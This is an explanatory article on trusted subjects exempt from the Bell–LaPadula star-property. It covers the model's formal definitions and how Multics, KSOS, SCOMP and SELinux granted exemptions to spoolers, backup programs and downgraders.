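# Trusted subjects: programs exempt from the Bell–LaPadula star-property

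## What does the star-property forbid, and why does a working system need exceptions?

The Bell–LaPadula model is a mathematical description of a multilevel secure (MLS) system, a computer that holds classified information and serves users who are not all cleared for all of it. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the model for the US Air Force at MITRE, a research organisation. *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model* (Bell, 2005) dates Bell's modelling work to 1972–1975. The model's best-known rule, the star-property, stops a program from passing what it reads at one level to a lower level. Bell and LaPadula also allowed for "trusted subjects", programs on which the system does not enforce that rule. Both the rule and some of the reasons for breaking it come from the way armed forces handle paper documents.

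### Levels and dominance

The US military ranks information by how much its disclosure could harm national security. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, lists the ranks as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. A person gets a clearance up to one of these ranks after an investigation, which is more extensive for higher ranks. Few people need everything at a given rank, so some subject areas form compartments that require their own clearance. To read a document marked "SECRET, NUCLEAR", a person needs clearance for both the secret rank and the nuclear compartment. If a document belongs to several compartments, its readers must be cleared for all of them.

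A security level is the pair of a rank and a set of compartments, which may be empty. Level (a, C) *dominates* level (b, D) if and only if

a ≥ b and C ⊇ D,

that is, if the rank is at least as high and the compartments include all of the other level's compartments. This gives only a partial order, because some pairs of levels have no higher member. Bellovin (2005) uses such a pair in his lecture slides: (Secret, {Subs}) and (Top Secret, {Planes}). Top Secret outranks Secret, but {Planes} does not include {Subs}, so neither level dominates the other. Someone cleared for Top Secret aircraft matters may not read a merely Secret file on submarines.

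Any two levels have a lowest level that dominates both. For Bellovin's pair it is (Top Secret, {Planes, Subs}), so a report that draws on both files belongs at that level or higher. Any two levels also have a highest level that both dominate. An order with these two properties is a lattice, hence the term "lattice of security levels".

### The two rules

The model divides a computer into subjects, which are active entities, and objects, which hold information. A subject is usually a process acting for a user, and an object might be a file or a message. Every object has a level. Every subject has a clearance, which is the highest level it may ever read, and a *current level*, which is at or below its clearance. An officer cleared for Secret can log in at Unclassified to write to a supplier, and the editor she starts runs at Unclassified.

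The simple security property, usually shortened to "no read up", allows a subject to read an object only if the subject's clearance dominates the object's level.

As Landwehr sets it out from the original reports, the star-property compares an object's level with the subject's current level, and the condition depends on the type of access. A subject may append to an object without reading it only if the object's level dominates the subject's current level. It may both read and write an object only if the two levels are equal. It may read an object without writing to it only if its current level dominates the object's. The read condition includes the simple security property, since a subject's current level cannot exceed its clearance. In practice, people use "star-property" to mean only the ban on writing down. Landwehr also gives a shorter version by Feiertag and colleagues that is closer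 to the purpose. It lets a subject modify one object in a way that depends on another only if the modified object's level is at least that of the other.

A program running at Secret may read an Unclassified file and add a line to a Top Secret log that it cannot read. It may not write anything to an Unclassified file, even if the text has nothing to do with Secret information. Data can move freely to higher levels, even if it is harmful. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) reports that in 1984 the virus researcher Fred Cohen released a virus at the unclassified level of a system built on the model, and it spread rapidly to every higher level. The implementation was not at fault, because the model protects secrecy but does not protect programs from contamination.

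### The Trojan horse

The ban on writing down is harder to explain than the obvious rule that uncleared people should not read secrets, because the ban seems to restrain people who already hold a clearance.

Suppose an officer opens a Secret file in a text editor that runs at Secret. Someone else wrote the editor, as is nearly always the case, and that programmer has no clearance. He has added a few lines that copy whatever the officer opens into an Unclassified file in his own directory, and he later reads the copy. This does not break the simple security property, because the editor reads only what the officer may read and anyone may read an Unclassified file. Yet the programmer now has the secret, and the officer does not know it. A program that offers a useful service and leaks data on the side is a Trojan horse. Ordinary file permissions do not stop it either, because the editor runs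 with the officer's permissions and the programmer can easily give her permission to write to his file.

ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built in the late 1960s and that ran at several sites in the Pentagon, had this hole. It did not let users open files above their level, and it gave each new file the highest level that the job had touched so far. But as Landwehr points out, a Trojan horse could still copy classified text into an existing unclassified file.

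The star-property prevents the leak whichever level the officer picks, as Cryptosmith argues using the example of a booby-trapped word-processor document. If she runs the editor at Secret, it can read her file but cannot write to the author's Unclassified file. If she runs it at Unclassified, it can write to the author's file but cannot read hers. Nobody has to inspect the editor, because the rule treats every program as if an enemy had written it. The system's owner can therefore run software of unknown origin on secret data. An exemption gives up this advantage for the program that receives it.

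### Why a person may handle both levels

Military security allows an officer who knows Secret information to write unclassified letters every day. She has passed an investigation and faces legal penalties if she handles classified information improperly. Landwehr describes pens and typewriters as simple, generally passive tools that cannot alter a document or disclose its contents unless the person using them knowingly cooperates, so vetting that person is enough.

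Vetting users and threatening them with prison is not enough to protect secrets on a computer, because a Trojan horse can copy Top Secret data into a low file while the user does nothing criminal or unusual. Cryptosmith rejects for this reason the argument that cleared users would never write secrets into a low file because doing so is a crime. Investigators have not vetted the code, and the threat of prison has no effect on what the code does. Even code without a Trojan horse is harder to vouch for than a pen. In Landwehr's example, recording a document's level correctly can depend on a terminal handler, a line editor, a file system and a disk handler, written by different people in different languages.

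The star-property is deliberately stricter than the rules for people. The officer can still work at both levels, but only in separate sessions, and programs in her Unclassified session cannot read her Secret files.

### What enforces the rules

A *reference monitor* checks each attempt by a subject to access an object and refuses any that the policy does not allow. It must resist tampering, be impossible to bypass, and be small and simple enough for outsiders to verify. In the early 1970s Roger Schell conceived the *security kernel*, a small, isolated part of the operating system that does this checking. The broader *trusted computing base* (TCB) includes the hardware, the kernel and any privileged program outside the kernel whose failure could break the security policy. Designers hoped to keep all of this small, prove it correct and ignore the remaining software. But by 1981 Landwehr was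 reporting that kernels for general-purpose operating systems tended to be fairly large and fairly slow.

The model's rules cover only the accesses it describes, but programs can also communicate through *covert channels*, which are paths that convey information although nobody designed them to. For instance, if a Secret program can see how much memory is free, a Top Secret program can send it a number by taking up or releasing memory.

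The *tranquillity principle* forbids any operation that changes the level of an object in use. Without it, a program that could not copy Secret text into an Unclassified file might instead relabel the Secret file as Unclassified. Landwehr writes that Bell and LaPadula adopted the principle while recognising that military security does not require it.

### Ordinary work that the rule blocks

In offices that handle classified paper, a security officer can lawfully downgrade a document that is classified higher than it needs to be, changing its stamp but not its words. In the model, tranquillity forbids changing the label, and the star-property forbids a program that has read the document from copying it into a lower-level file.

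The need comes up often because computers automatically over-classify documents. On ADEPT-50, a job's level could only rise during a session, so a harmless note written after reading a Secret file was classified Secret. Landwehr worried that routine over-classification would lead to routine downgrading, which would make an error or a deliberate leak harder to spot. Cryptosmith describes a similar problem in systems built on Bell–LaPadula, where a document must keep its old level even after users remove everything sensitive from it.

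Sanitisation, which means removing the sensitive parts of a document so that more readers can see the rest, shows most clearly that the star-property ignores content. Landwehr imagines a picture of the Statue of Liberty with the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". The picture and the caption could each be unclassified on their own, but together they might be top secret. A clerk can cut the two apart, but a program that has opened the combined document may not write the picture alone into an Unclassified file. The reference monitor compares only labels, so it cannot distinguish a sanitised extract from a stolen one.

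It is also hard to build that knowledge into a program. With paper documents, the author and a security officer decide together when a text is clean enough. Landwehr doubted that a completely general sanitisation program was feasible, though he expected automated techniques for highly formatted information within a few years. Military users could not always wait for a general solution. Cryptosmith mentions "sensor to shooter" systems, which have to send information down because they turn highly classified intelligence into orders for combat units whose radios receive at Secret or lower.

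Downgrading and sanitisation at least involve secrets. The star-property also gets in the way of plain housekeeping, and the shared printer is the standard example. A spooler is the program that queues files for a printer. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, takes the design one step at a time:

- If the spooler and all its queued files sit at the highest level, users at lower levels cannot look at their own files in the queue, even to see how a job is getting on.
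- Designers therefore usually give each queued file the level of its owner and run the spooler at the highest level, so that it can read them all.
- The spooler then cannot delete a file once it has printed it, because deletion modifies an object at a lower level.

Like the star-property's other restrictions, the ban on deletion guards against hostile programs. Users at the lower level can see which files have gone, and when, so a hostile spooler could send them a message through the order of its deletions. But the spooler has to delete printed files to clear its queue, so Rushby concludes that it seems to need permission to violate the star-property.

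Restoring files from a backup can also require an exemption. A program at the highest level can copy every file onto a tape of that level without breaking any rule. To restore the files, it must write each one back to its original level, which is a write down for every file below the highest level. Rushby quotes a description of KSOS, a secure operating system for the PDP-11 minicomputer, that lists dump and restore programs among its exempt software, along with the printer spoolers. A site could avoid the exemption by keeping a separate tape and running a separate restore for each level. But four ranks and ten compartments give 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 possible levels, so this would be a lot of work for the operators even if the site used only a small fraction of them.

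According to the KSOS description that Rushby quotes, such programs exist largely because an idealised multilevel policy does not match what real users need. Landwehr reached a similar conclusion in the same year, after surveying the models and the systems built on them. He wrote that the main problems with Bell–LaPadula lie "not in the things it allows, but in those it disallows", since its rules forbid many harmless actions. Designers could obey the model and accept severe limits on what their system did, or supply the missing functions and rely heavily on trusted processes, another name for trusted subjects. He thought an over-strict model erred on the safe side, but warned that it could produce systems their intended users would not accept.

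Cryptosmith, looking back from 2005, reports that in practice systems handled downgrading with privileged programs that bypassed the MLS mechanism. Nobody had to inspect the officer's editor, because the star-property confined it even if its author had hidden a Trojan horse in it. But the star-property does not confine an exempt spooler or downgrader, so somebody has to establish that its code does only what it should. Landwehr found little guidance in the Bell–LaPadula model on which processes could be trusted.

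## How does the Bell–LaPadula model define a trusted subject?

The Bell–LaPadula model applies the star-property only to a set of subjects written S′. Any subject outside this set is a trusted subject.

Bell and LaPadula gave the definition its standard form in their 1976 report *Unified Exposition and Multics Interpretation*. According to its introduction, reproduced in IEEE TCSP's *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, designers had previously needed three separate reports to use the model. McLean (1985) restates the 1976 definitions more compactly in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, and the account below mostly follows him.

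### The state of the system

The model treats a computer as a machine that moves from one state to the next as subjects make requests. A state has four parts:

- *b* is the set of current accesses. Each member is a triple (s, o, x), which means that subject s now has access to object o in mode x.
- *M* is the access matrix. Its entry for s and o lists the modes in which s may have access to o.
- *f* is a group of three functions that give the levels: clearance(s), current(s) and level(o).
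- *H* is the hierarchy of objects, such as a tree of directories and files.

The matrix records which accesses the system permits, and *b* records which are currently open. The security conditions apply to the triples in *b*.

The model has four main access modes, which Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, distinguishes by whether the subject can view the object's contents and whether it can alter them. He warns that the modes are abstract and need not match the modes of the same name on a real computer. For instance, the model's write mode includes reading, but Unix write permission does not.

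Three conditions make a state secure. *Discretionary security* requires the matrix to list the mode of every current access. The other two conditions compare levels:

| Mode | What the subject can do | Simple security | Star-property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | View | clearance(s) dominates level(o) | current(s) dominates level(o) |
| Append | Alter | No condition | level(o) dominates current(s) |
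| Write | View and alter | clearance(s) dominates level(o) | current(s) equals level(o) |
| Execute | Neither | No condition | No condition |

The 1976 report also words the star-property without the current level. As quoted in Hook's *Lecture 4* (2008), if a subject can observe one object and alter another at the same time, the second object's level must dominate the first's. The two versions are nearly equivalent, but they differ, for example, over a subject that runs at Unclassified, reads a Secret file within its clearance and alters nothing. The wording about pairs of objects allows this because it restricts only subjects that can also alter an object, but the condition in the table forbids it.

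### The star-property relative to S′

Let S′ be any subset of the system's subjects. A state satisfies the star-property *relative to S′* if the last column of the table holds for every triple in *b* whose subject belongs to S′. That column does not apply to the other subjects. A state is secure if it satisfies simple security, discretionary security and the star-property relative to S′. The Basic Security Theorem, whose value McLean disputes, extends this definition from single states to everything a system does.

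If S′ contains every subject, the star-property applies to all of them, as it did originally, and if S′ is empty, it applies to none. Every program could then copy Secret text into Unclassified files, wherever the access matrix allowed it, and the state would still count as secure.

The set S′ is not part of the state, so no request that a subject makes can change it. Somebody has to decide which subjects belong to it before the model applies. A subject is either in S′ or not, so the definition has no way to exempt it for only one file, for only one pair of levels, or for appending but not writing.

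### The rules that still apply

A trusted subject must still obey simple security and discretionary security. Under the access rules in *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), the system checks the access matrix when any subject asks to read an object. It also compares the object's level with the subject's *current level* if the subject is untrusted (in S′), or with the subject's *clearance* if it is trusted. A trusted subject running at Unclassified can therefore read a Secret file if it has a Secret clearance.

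When a trusted subject asks to append, the system checks only the matrix, because simple security sets no condition on appending and the star-property does not apply. The levels therefore limit what a trusted subject can read but not where it can append.

The matrix may also be a weak barrier. In Bell's version, the directory above an object stores the object's matrix entries, and any subject with write access to that directory can change them. Unlike an ordinary subject, a trusted subject running at Secret can have write access to an Unclassified directory if the matrix permits it, and it could then grant itself append access to the files inside.

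### An example with an editor and a downgrader

Suppose there are two levels, U (Unclassified) and S (Secret), with U below S. An editor *e* and a downgrader *d* both have clearance S and run at current level S. There is a plan *p* at level S and a public notice *n* at level U. The matrix permits every access in the example. The downgrader is trusted and the editor is not, so S′ = {e}. The current accesses are

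b = {(e, p, read), (d, p, read), (d, n, append)}.

Both reads satisfy simple security, because clearance S dominates level S. The editor's read also satisfies the star-property, because its current level is S. For the remaining triple, (d, n, append), the star-property would require the level of *n* to dominate the current level of *d*, and U does not dominate S. The state is still secure, because *d* is not in S′ and the star-property therefore does not apply to it.

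Adding (e, n, append) would make the state insecure because *e* belongs to S′, even though the levels are the same as in the downgrader's append and the matrix permits the access. A system that follows the model must refuse the request.

With S′ = {e, d}, the first state is also insecure. With S′ empty, the second state is secure, although the editor can copy the plan into the notice. The exemption does not let *d* read files above its clearance, which is S, so a state in which *d* read a Top Secret file would be insecure whatever S′ contained.

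The triples do not record what *d* does with its access. It might append a paragraph that a security officer has approved, or the entire plan. The set *b* is the same in both cases, so both count as secure under the model.

### How the exemption entered the model

The first report in the series, also titled *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), set out a general model of a computer system with precise definitions of security and compromise. The second introduced the star-property and applied it to every subject. Bell added the exemption in the third report (April 1974) and credited E. L. Burke with the insights that led to it.

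Bell began by reviewing the original argument for the star-property. A subject that can read a high object and alter a lower one at the same time *might* put information from the first into the second. The label on the lower object would then be wrong, and the system could no longer control the information accurately. The system must therefore prevent that combination of accesses.

Bell saw a gap in the word "might", because some subjects may never mix information of different levels, even when they have the opportunity. The earlier report had used the star-property as if "no subject could be trusted not to mix classified information", and Bell dropped that assumption. He called the change to the mathematics "nearly trivial". In the proofs, each argument about a subject had to include the condition that the subject belongs to S′.

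Bell based his argument for the exemption on this general possibility and did not name a particular program as the motivating example. The printer spooler fits his reasoning well, because a correct spooler never copies the text of one file into another.

The downgrader fits the definition less well, because its job is to move information from a high object to a low one. This is harmless only if someone with authority has approved the release. Landwehr later gave a broader description that covers both programs. He described a trusted subject as one that the system's owner can rely on to keep information safe, even when its open accesses violate the star-property.

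Trusted subjects were an established part of the model by 1976, and the IEEE TCSP collection lists "trusted subject" as a keyword for that year's report.

### Trusted and trustworthy

Bell allowed a subject to be exempt from the star-property only if someone had demonstrated that it would not commit the kind of compromise the property is meant to prevent. This standard is demanding because it covers what the program will do in future, not just what it has done in tests.

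Bell states the requirement in prose but not in his formal definition. He first describes S′ as the set of subjects that are untrustworthy and may mix information, but the definition a page later allows S′ to be "any subset" of the subjects. A system's owner could therefore leave a program full of errors out of S′, and it would have the same formal status as one that experts had studied for years.

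Bell used "trustworthy" and "trusted" for the same subjects, but it is useful to distinguish them. A subject is *trusted* if the system does not enforce the star-property on it, and *trustworthy* if there is good evidence that it behaves as the policy requires. The officer's text editor may be flawless and still belong to S′, because nobody has needed to check it. A downgrader outside S′ may contain a Trojan horse, which is dangerous because the system does not enforce the star-property that would otherwise stop the leak.

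### Changing the current level

An untrusted subject can also read a Secret file and later write to an Unclassified one, if it changes its current level in between. Bell introduced the current level in the same 1974 report, largely to make the checks quicker. The system usually needs only one comparison, whereas before it had to compare each newly requested object with all the objects the subject already had open.

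A subject may change its current level if the new level does not exceed its clearance and is consistent with all the accesses it still has open. In the example, *e* cannot move down to U while it is reading *p*, so it must first release *p*. It can then move to U and append to *n*, and every state along the way is secure even though *e* belongs to S′. The downgrader does not need these steps because it can have both objects open at once.

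This sequence is safe only if *e* has not kept a copy of the plan. The state lists the objects that a subject has open, but not what the subject has in memory. A real system therefore has to clear the program's working memory before lowering the level, or make the user start a new session.

In his 1988 paper, Bell described a version of the model that replaces the single current level with two. A subject may view objects up to its *view-maximum* and alter objects down to its *alter-minimum*. If both are S, the subject is restricted in the same way as the editor. If the view-maximum is S and the alter-minimum is U, the subject can read *p* and append to *n* without violating that version's star-property. The alter-minimum therefore limits how far down the subject can write, which membership of S′ cannot do.

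### Highly cleared users

A high clearance does not make a subject trusted. It lets the subject read at higher levels, but does not let it write to lower ones. When an officer with a Top Secret clearance starts an ordinary editor, the editor belongs to S′ like anyone else's. It is also a more attractive place to hide a Trojan horse than an editor run by someone with a lower clearance, because it can read more.

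A trusted subject does not need a high clearance either. The downgrader in the example has only a Secret clearance, and a program that moved files from Confidential to Unclassified would need only a Confidential one. A clearance depends on investigating a person, whereas Bell's requirement for an exemption concerns how a subject, which in practice is usually a program, behaves.

### Kernel code

To check accesses, the security kernel must keep information about subjects and objects at every level. The model represents the kernel's work as the rules that take the system from one state to the next, not as the actions of a subject, so the kernel's own reading and writing never appear as triples in *b*. The kernel is neither in S′ nor exempt from the star-property, because the property applies only to subjects.

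Designers still have to get this code right. Landwehr reports that Jonathan Millen of MITRE and others noticed that the kernel's internal variables could carry information from high-level processes to low-level ones. A high-level process makes a request that changes a variable, and a later request by a low-level process returns a different result because of that change. Even the error code the kernel returns when it refuses a request can reveal information. These leaks can occur even when both processes obey simple security and the star-property.

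Moving a downgrading function from a trusted process into the kernel therefore shortens the list of trusted subjects, but the system relies on that function as much as before.

### The version for KSOS

Richard Feiertag and colleagues at SRI International, a research institute in California, reformulated the model so that software could help prove that a design obeyed it. They used this version for KSOS, the PDP-11 operating system. As Landwehr describes it, its informal aim is to stop a high-level process from affecting a lower-level one in any way, which is stricter than controlling access to files.

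The SRI version has *function references* and *state variables* in place of subjects and objects. A function reference is a call to a system function with particular arguments, and in practice it has the current level of the process that makes the call. A state variable is a piece of stored information with a level of its own. For a function reference f, there are three conditions on secrecy:

- (a) If f depends on variable v, then level(f) dominates level(v).
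- (b) If f can change variable v₂ in a way that depends on variable v₁, then level(v₂) dominates level(v₁).
- (c) If f can affect variable v, then level(v) dominates level(f).

Condition (a) corresponds roughly to simple security and (c) to the star-property. Condition (b), which covers functions that both read and write, is a problem for trusted functions because it combines a limit on reading with a limit on writing. Exempting a function from (b) altogether would remove both limits.

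The SRI group therefore split the condition. If f can change v₂ in a way that depends on v₁, then:

- (b′) level(v₂) dominates level(v₁), or level(f) dominates level(v₁).
- (b″) level(v₂) dominates level(v₁), or level(v₂) dominates level(f).

The two halves, (b′) and (b″), are together equivalent to (b). If a function satisfies both, then f dominates v₁ by (b′) and v₂ dominates f by (b″), so v₂ dominates v₁.

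Conditions (a) and (b′) now make up simple security, while (b″) and (c) make up the star-property. An ordinary function must satisfy all four conditions, but one with permission to violate the star-property must satisfy only (a) and (b′).

Suppose the downgrader's function runs at S and copies from a state variable *p* at S to a state variable *n* at U. It satisfies (a) because S dominates S. It satisfies (b′) for the same reason, even though the level of *n* does not dominate that of *p*. It fails (b″) and (c) because U does not dominate S, but the downgrader is exempt from those conditions. The same call by the editor also fails them, and the editor is not exempt.

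The downgrader must still meet the remaining conditions. If its function ran at U, it would fail (a) and (b′), because U does not dominate the level of *p*. Under Bell's 1974 rules, a trusted subject running at U may read *p* as long as its clearance is S. The SRI version is stricter here because the level at which a trusted function runs limits what it can read.

The same approach works for *integrity*, the protection of information against improper change. The SRI conditions include integrity levels, which rise with the damage that an unauthorised change could do. KSOS was to have three, for users, operators and the system administrator. The *simple integrity property* stops a function from relying on information of lower integrity than its own. A program that runs at the administrator's level and acts on a user's request needs an exemption from this property, but it must still satisfy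 (b″) and (c), including their integrity clauses. A designer can grant an exemption for secrecy without granting one for integrity, or the reverse, which a single set S′ does not allow.

Landwehr learned from Feiertag that the published version of (b′) contained two mistaken equal signs and that (b″) was missing. Even when the conditions are stated correctly, a trusted function that satisfies (a) and (b′) can copy all of *p* into *n*, because both conditions check only levels, not the content of the copied text.

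## Which programs were exempt, and how did they use the exemption?

Designers exempted two kinds of program. Administrative programs log users in, run printers, make backups and repair damage, so they must handle data at every level. Guards and downgraders are designed to send information to a lower level, and it is hard to tell a proper release from an improper one.

### The Multics design of 1973

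In *Design for Multics Security Enhancements*, Whitmore, Bensoussan and colleagues (1973) reviewed the service programs of Multics and decided which of them could obey the level rules. Multics was a time-sharing system that MIT, Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric began in 1965 and Honeywell later sold. They did the work for the Air Force Data Services Center, which served Air Force headquarters and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The centre wasted capacity by using a separate computer for each clearance, and it wanted Secret and Top Secret users to share one Multics machine.

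The study ran from July to October 1973, some months before Bell added trusted subjects to the model. Edmund Burke of MITRE was on the study team. He was apparently the E. L. Burke whom Bell later credited, so the idea may have come from the Multics service programs.

Under the design's "fixed level property", a process keeps one level for its whole life and may not read above it or write below it. Whitmore and colleagues found that some service processes could not do their jobs at any single level without breaking this rule. They still gave every process the level that caused the fewest violations. They also required the exempt programs to apply the basic security rules in their own code. For instance, the program that retrieves lost files may write to files of any level, but only to restore data that belongs at that level.

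The table gives their decisions for the main service processes. The last column is an inference from the access that each process needs.

| Process | Level | Work outside the rules | What a hostile version could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| System control (login, accounting, start-up) | Unclassified | Receives messages from every level, attaches devices of any level, reads Top Secret tapes when reloading files | Contents of messages, and any file during a reload |
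| I/O coordinator (print, card and tape queues) | Lowest possible | Reads and deletes requests at every level, deletes files after printing | Details of requests |
| Printer driver | Level of the printer | None | Nothing to a lower-level file |
| Backup | Highest | None, after a change to the system | A pattern of dates |
| Retriever | Highest | Creates and changes files at every level | Any file on a backup tape |
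| Repair | Highest | Writes down on occasion | Anything |

This was a plan, and Honeywell changed some details while building the system. The plan was also based on the assumption that no user would mount a determined attack. The table is therefore better evidence of which jobs needed an exemption than of how well Multics resisted abuse.

### Login and accounting

The system control process checks each user's login and starts a process in the user's name. It runs at Unclassified because the files that register and bill users are Unclassified. Its messages to users' processes go to the same level or a higher one, which the rules allow.

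A process needs the exemption to reply to a lower-level one, as when a Top Secret user asks to log out and a Top Secret process sends a message to the Unclassified control process. Each such message is 72 bits long, according to *Multics Security Model* (Tague and Margulies, 1985), so a hostile program could put 72 bits of a secret file into each one. The control process must therefore act on the request and keep the message's contents out of any file that low-level users can read.

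A Top Secret program can also leak information, more slowly, through accounting: by using more or less processor time, it changes the bill in an Unclassified file. The designers saw a similar danger in the process that graphs system performance, and thought it should probably run at the highest level because its figures might carry information. That choice avoids an exemption but over-classifies the graphs. Running billing the same way would have made routine administration a Top Secret job.

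Apart from writing down, the login program must also be trusted to set the level of each user's process correctly. Multics limits that level by four maximums: one for the person, two for the project and one for the communication line. If the program misread them and started a Secret user's process at Top Secret, every later check would use the wrong level and allow access the user should not have.

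Multics users choose their level when they log in. A system that lets users change levels during a session needs another trusted program, which must also clear text from the old level off the screen.

### Printing

The spooler in Rushby's account ran at the highest level and had to write down in order to delete printed files. Whitmore and colleagues instead gave each printer a driver process, which runs at the printer's level and obeys all the rules. One I/O coordinator, running at the lowest possible level, hands out the jobs and needs permission to read the queue of requests at every level. It also deletes files after printing if their owners have asked it to. The drivers cannot delete files, because an operator may have to restart a failed job, which requires the file.

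The coordinator thus reads up, whereas Rushby's spooler writes down. Either way, a process that has read high-level information can write to low-level files, so moving the process to a different level does not remove the need for trust. Limiting what the process can read does help. The coordinator handles the requests, and only the drivers read the files. If the system gives the coordinator access only to the queues, a fault in it could reveal that a Top Secret user printed a certain file at a certain time, but not the file's contents.

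Some of the protection depends on people. Each printout begins with a banner that users cannot alter, showing the printer's level in large letters. Punched cards come out loose, so the design assigns a card colour to each classification, but the software cannot detect whether the operator has loaded the right colour. Downgrading a deck requires the System Security Officer's approval, and staff must repunch the whole deck on cards of another colour and destroy the original.

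### Backup, retrieval and repair

Copying files to a tape of the highest level needs no exemption, but the Multics backup process also recorded the date of each copy. Recording the date required permission to modify the directory that held the file, and there were directories at every level.

Whitmore and colleagues planned a new call to the most privileged part of the operating system that would set the date and require only permission to read the file. They could then state that the backup process would not violate any of the level rules. But a Top Secret process would still be changing a lower-level directory when it set the date. A hostile backup program could record a date for some files and skip others, and anyone who could list the directory would see the pattern. The new call would limit this channel to one date per file, much less than free write access to every directory would allow.

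The retriever, which recovers single files from tape at users' request, does write down, because it reads tapes that contain everything on the system and creates files at every level. The designers looked for cases in which it might declassify something by accident. Suppose somebody deletes a Top Secret directory and creates a Secret one with the same name. If a user then asks for a file from the old directory, restoring it to the new one would make a Top Secret file Secret, so the retriever must reject the request. If the new directory has a higher level than the old one, the file takes the higher level.

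Since retrieval could not lower a file's level, Whitmore and colleagues were willing to let users make requests by telephone. They still saw a danger that a caller could have an old copy written over someone's current file, or have a file placed in a directory where other people could read it. They wanted the caller firmly identified before a file was placed in such a directory, and whenever the file lay outside the users' own part of the file system.

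Two repair processes have the widest exemption. They make emergency fixes and need almost unlimited access, but their use of the exemption is described only as an occasional possible need to "write down". Because nobody could list in advance what they would have to do, the design restricts who may use them. Only the System Security Officer knows their passwords, which he gives out at his discretion and changes after each use.

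### How Multics granted exemptions

The design describes each exemption by a triple (P, O, T), which means that process P may violate the level rules for object O during time interval T. A single exemption can be wide or narrow. For an I/O coordinator that has to read a Top Secret queue, Whitmore and colleagues give three versions:

- All files, for as long as the process exists.
- All message queues, for as long as the process exists.
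- All message queues, but only while the process is running inside a protected part of the operating system.

Each version grants the program enough privilege to do its work, but less than the version before. The object could even be a single queue for a single printer. The Bell–LaPadula model has no such gradations, because a subject is either in the set S′ or outside it.

The team considered two ways of granting exemptions. Under the *privileged function* approach, the operating system offers a special call for each exempt operation and lets only certain processes use it. The exemption lasts only for the call, and the system can easily record each use. But many standard library programs would need special versions, and the approach does not suit every operation. For example, a process that receives messages cannot know in advance when one will arrive. Under the *privileged process* approach,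 a switch turns off the level checks for a process. The switch is easy to build, but the exemption then covers everything the process does, and a reader of the program's code cannot see which lines depend on it. The team expected to combine the two approaches.

By 1985 Multics had separate switches for different kinds of object. The help text *set_system_priv* (1985) lists seven privileges, which a process can turn on and off one at a time:

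- *seg* for files, which Multics calls segments, and *dir* for directories.
- *ipc* for messages between processes, and *comm* for communications.
- *rcp* for the management of resources such as tape drives.
- *ring1* for subsystems in ring 1, a protected layer just outside the innermost part of the operating system.
- *soos* for items that the system has put out of service for security reasons. One such item is a directory with a lower level than the directory above it, because a program could use it to write down.

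The privileges lift the rules of the access isolation mechanism, the part of Multics that compares levels. These rules forbid reading up as well as writing down, so the exemption is potentially wider than the one in the Bell–LaPadula model, where a trusted subject may not read above its clearance. Other protections stay in force, including the lists of who may use each file. Turning a privilege on requires access to a restricted entry point. According to the help text, the user must then "carefully check" that nothing protected gets out by accident.

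In the same year, Tague and Margulies compare Multics with the model and state that every change a process makes must conform to the star-property, which is true only when the process's privileges are off. They mention privilege when they discuss changes to labels, but not when they describe processes. The issue concerned few customers at first, since Clingen and Van Vleck (1981) report in *Implementation of Security Concepts in a Large-Scale System* that only a few Multics sites had turned on the access isolation mechanism.

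### Labels and mail

A program that edits labels can do the most damage with only a small write-down, because changing "Secret" to "Unclassified" alters one word but releases the whole file. Tague and Margulies write that a label in Multics stays fixed unless someone uses a privilege or returns the object to the system. Returning an object is safe only if it is empty, so a tape or disk keeps its level after use until a security administrator clears it.

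Mail is awkward because one mailbox may hold messages of several levels. If the mailbox had a single level, it would have to be the highest, and a Secret user could not read Secret mail in it. Multics instead gives each message its own label and applies the rules to messages:

- A process may add a message at its own level or a higher one.
- It may read messages at its own level and below.
- It may delete a message only at exactly its own level.

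In the mail system, a Top Secret user can read a Secret message but has to log in at Secret to delete it, so no user's process needs an exemption. But the mailbox is a single file with contents at several levels, and the code that manages it must write to that file for users at all of those levels. The system therefore still depends on trusted code, which runs in ring 1, but that code serves all users and offers only a few operations.

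An application that does more than deliver messages conflicts with the star-property more often. Landwehr lists SIGMA among the systems based on the Bell–LaPadula model. It was the message system for the Military Message Experiment, which tested computerised message handling at a US military headquarters in Hawaii in the late 1970s. SIGMA ran on an ordinary operating system, but its designers planned it as if it ran on a security kernel. Military rules allow an officer to copy an unclassified paragraph out of a Secret message, but the star-property forbids it. SIGMA's design gave such steps to a trusted process, which asked the user to confirm them. Confirmation helps only if the user understands what is about to be moved, and a user who sees the question many times a day may stop reading it. Researchers later wrote a separate security model for message systems.

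### KSOS and SCOMP

The KSOS designers called their exempt programs "non-kernel security-related software". These included the spoolers, the dump and restore programs, and the software for logging in and changing levels. A user's ordinary programs ran on top of a layer that imitated the Unix operating system, and the separation of levels did not depend on that layer. SCOMP, a secure system that Honeywell built on its Level 6 minicomputer, also had trusted software outside its kernel for tasks such as logging in and changing a session's level.

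The hardware also affected how much code had to be trusted. Walker explains in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* that on the PDP-11 a device such as a disk has direct access to memory. A faulty driver could therefore bypass every check, so KSOS had to keep its drivers in the kernel. Honeywell added hardware to the Level 6 that controls memory access by devices in the same way as any other access, which removed the need to trust the drivers. Kernel drivers are not trusted subjects, but they add to the code that someone has to check.

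### A modern example in SELinux

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) is a set of access controls that the US National Security Agency developed for the Linux kernel. In its optional multilevel mode, each process has a current level and a clearance, much as in the Bell–LaPadula model. The standard policy normally lets a process write to a file only if the file's level equals the process's current level.

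SELinux also assigns every process a *type*, which groups it with programs that do the same job. The policy grants exemptions by attaching named attributes to types:

| Attribute | What a process of that type may do |
|---|---|
| mlsfilereadtoclr | Read files up to its clearance, not just its current level |
| mlsfileread | Read files of any level |
| mlsfilewritetoclr | Write to files between its current level and its clearance |
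| mlsfilewrite | Write to files of any level |
| mlsfileupgrade | Raise the level of a file |
| mlsfiledowngrade | Lower the level of a file |

A trusted subject in Bell's 1974 version has roughly the powers of *mlsfilereadtoclr* and *mlsfilewrite* together. SELinux can grant one without the other. It can also grant more than Bell allowed, because *mlsfileread* lets a program read files above its clearance.

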